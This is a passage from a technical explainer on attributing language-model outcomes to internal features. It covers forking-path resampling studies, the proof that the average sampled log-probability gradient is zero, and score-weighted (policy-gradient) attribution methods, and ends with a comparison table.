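Like an ordinary graph, the method treats the tokens in each text as fixed, so a feature that made the model write "red" instead of "blue" gets no credit for how that choice affected the rest of the text.

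### When one token decides the answer

How much this matters depends on how often a single choice changes the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* using GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They took one answer to each question. At every token position in that answer, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times, and recorded the final answers.

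In one case, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the right one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, and from then on nearly all continuations ended with the wrong actress. If it had written "Robin" there, the final answers would have been completely different. Some turning points were less obvious. In a maths problem, the most common answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

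The researchers used a statistical test to find sudden changes in the distribution of final answers. They found at least one in 43% of answers to MMLU questions and in 63% of answers to a task of joining the last letters of four names. They found none in a simple puzzle about flipping coins. These rates come from about 30 questions per task, because analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

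The actress example shows why a final answer can be a poor target token. By the end of the text, the model was almost certain to write "Mia Sara" because it had already named her. A trace from that answer would probably lead back to the earlier mention and explain little else. Tracing the difference between the "Mia" and "Robin" logits at token 34 would be more informative. Resampling can therefore help a researcher choose where to run an ordinary single-token trace.

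In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured smaller effects in a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. They chose 500 uncertain points in its solutions to maths problems. At each point, they sampled 128 continuations for every next token with a probability of at least 1% and counted how many reached the right answer. On average, the best token at a given point had a success rate 7.3 percentage points higher than the worst.

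Much of that gap could be sampling noise. Each point had about five tokens to compare. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 50%, the best and worst observed rates would differ by about 10 percentage points on average in samples of this size. With a true rate of 90%, they would differ by about 6.

Some of the differences seem to be real, because Yang and colleagues could partly predict them from the model's activations. A linear predictor that used only four entries of an MLP layer's output ranked pairs of tokens correctly 58.7% of the time. Ranking by the model's own probabilities was correct 50.9% of the time, hardly better than chance. Using a similar predictor to choose up to 64 tokens per solution raised the success rate on new problems from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points.

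A circuit that explains why a token was likely may provide almost no information about whether that token led to a good answer. Finding the features that affect the outcome requires a target that includes the outcome.

### Why the average gradient is zero

The obvious approach would be to sample many complete texts and average the gradient of each text's log-probability. This gives every prompt feature a credit of exactly zero. To see why, let y be a complete continuation and p(y) its probability. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1:

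Σ p(y) = 1

Changing a feature's activation h can move probability from some continuations to others, but the total always stays at 1. The derivative of the total is therefore zero:

Σ ∂p(y)/∂h = 0

By the chain rule, ∂p(y)/∂h equals p(y) × ∂log p(y)/∂h. Substituting this gives

Σ p(y) × ∂log p(y)/∂h = 0

The left side is the average gradient over the model's own samples. Multiplying the gradient by a prompt feature's activation still gives an average of zero, because the activation is the same for every continuation. The result holds on average if the samples come from the model's actual distribution and run to their natural end or to the same fixed length. Removing duplicates or unlikely tokens can make the average nonzero, but it then partly reflects how the researcher selected the samples.

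The example with "red" and "blue" shows the cancellation. Switching off the feature lowered the probability of "red" from 0.6 to 0.5, so the feature must add log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, to the difference between the two logits. Its credit for the log-probability of "red" is 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.162. For "blue", it is −0.6 × 0.405, or −0.243. The average over samples is

0.6 × 0.162 − 0.4 × 0.243 = 0

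Grouping the samples avoids this problem. If we average only over the texts with "red", the feature gets a credit of 0.162. In general, the average gradient within a group is the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, so it shows which features make that kind of text more likely.

The demeaned logits that Cho and colleagues use don't cancel either, because they subtract an unweighted average over the vocabulary instead of a probability-weighted one. If the feature in the example acts only by raising the "red" logit, its average credit is about 0.6 × 0.405, or 0.243. This number would be the same if "red" and "blue" always led to the same answer, so it measures how much the feature supports what the model tends to write rather than how much it changes the outcome.

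### Adding an outcome score

Another solution is to give each text a score R(y), such as 1 for answer A and 0 for any other answer. The gradient of the average score is

Σ p(y) × R(y) × ∂log p(y)/∂h

Reinforcement learning uses this formula, called the policy gradient, to adjust a model's weights. Here, one keeps the weights fixed and uses it to assign credit to features. In the example, where answer A had a probability of 0.9 after "red" and 0.1 after "blue", the feature's credit is

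0.6 × 0.9 × 0.162 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.243 ≈ 0.078

This is very close to the true effect of 0.08, which the ordinary graph for answer A missed.

Because the plain average is zero, subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the expected result, but it can make the estimate less noisy. A common choice is the average score before the token, which is 0.58 here. The score minus this average is called the advantage. It is +0.32 for "red" and −0.48 for "blue", and the feature's credit is still 0.078. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses the advantage to measure how important a reasoning step is, by comparing how often solutions succeed when resampled from before and after the step.

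One proposal combines policy gradients with integrated gradients to find whole circuits. Each connection gets a setting between 0, where it carries the value from a contrasting prompt, and 1, where it carries its normal value. The researcher samples reasoning texts at several settings in between and averages the gradients, weighted by the score. The method would credit a connection for changing which words the model writes, as well as for its effect on the final answer.

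The proposal's author had not implemented it. Every setting needs new samples from a partly altered model, which standard software for fast sampling doesn't support. The estimates might also be too noisy to use, since a small change early in a long text can alter everything after it.

In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a closely related method on neurons and SAE features. They sample three or five solutions to each maths problem and score them. The advantage of a solution is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. They weight the gradients in a ten-step version of integrated gradients by this advantage. If all the solutions to a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing.

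The strongest result comes from removing the highest-ranked features in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features lowered it to 59.8%. On a test of general instructions, removing the highest-ranked features did no more harm than removing random ones, so these features seem to matter specifically for mathematics.

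Amplifying the selected features had a much smaller effect. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, rose from 82.4% to 84.8%, while amplifying random components gave 82.9%. The smaller effect isn't surprising, because it is usually easier to break a computation than to improve it.

Li and colleagues also checked whether removing the neurons their ranking found has a large effect. They switched off random groups of neurons, took the neurons in the groups that reduced accuracy the most as a reference set, and compared this set with the top 5% of their ranking. The overlap was 30%, against 9% for the best of three other attribution methods and 6% for chance. In a model that writes about 4,000 tokens per solution, the overlap was 25%, while the other methods were close to chance. Including the outcome helps with long texts, but the ranking still misses most of the neurons in the reference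 set. That set may itself be noisy, because an unimportant neuron can end up in a group with an important one.

The attributions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model took two hours on one GPU. The estimates were unreliable with ten or fewer problems and became more stable with 20 or more. The result is a ranked list of components, with each one's effects summed over the whole solution. It doesn't show when a feature mattered or how the features influence each other.

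### Choosing between the targets

A target can be built from sampled continuations by either grouping the texts or scoring them. The table compares both with a single target token.

| | One target token | Grouped continuations | Scored continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Why did the model predict this token here? | Which prompt features support each kind of answer? | Which components make a good outcome more likely? |
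| Output | A graph from the prompt to one logit | Clusters of texts, each with a list of prompt features | A ranked list of neurons or features |
| Cost | One backward pass for each feature traced | Hundreds of samples per prompt and a gradient for every sampled token | Several complete solutions per problem, with repeated backward passes through each |
| Main blind spot | Other tokens the model could have written, and their consequences | Intermediate steps, and how features change the outcome through the tokens sampled | How the components interact, and any effect that the score doesn't measure |
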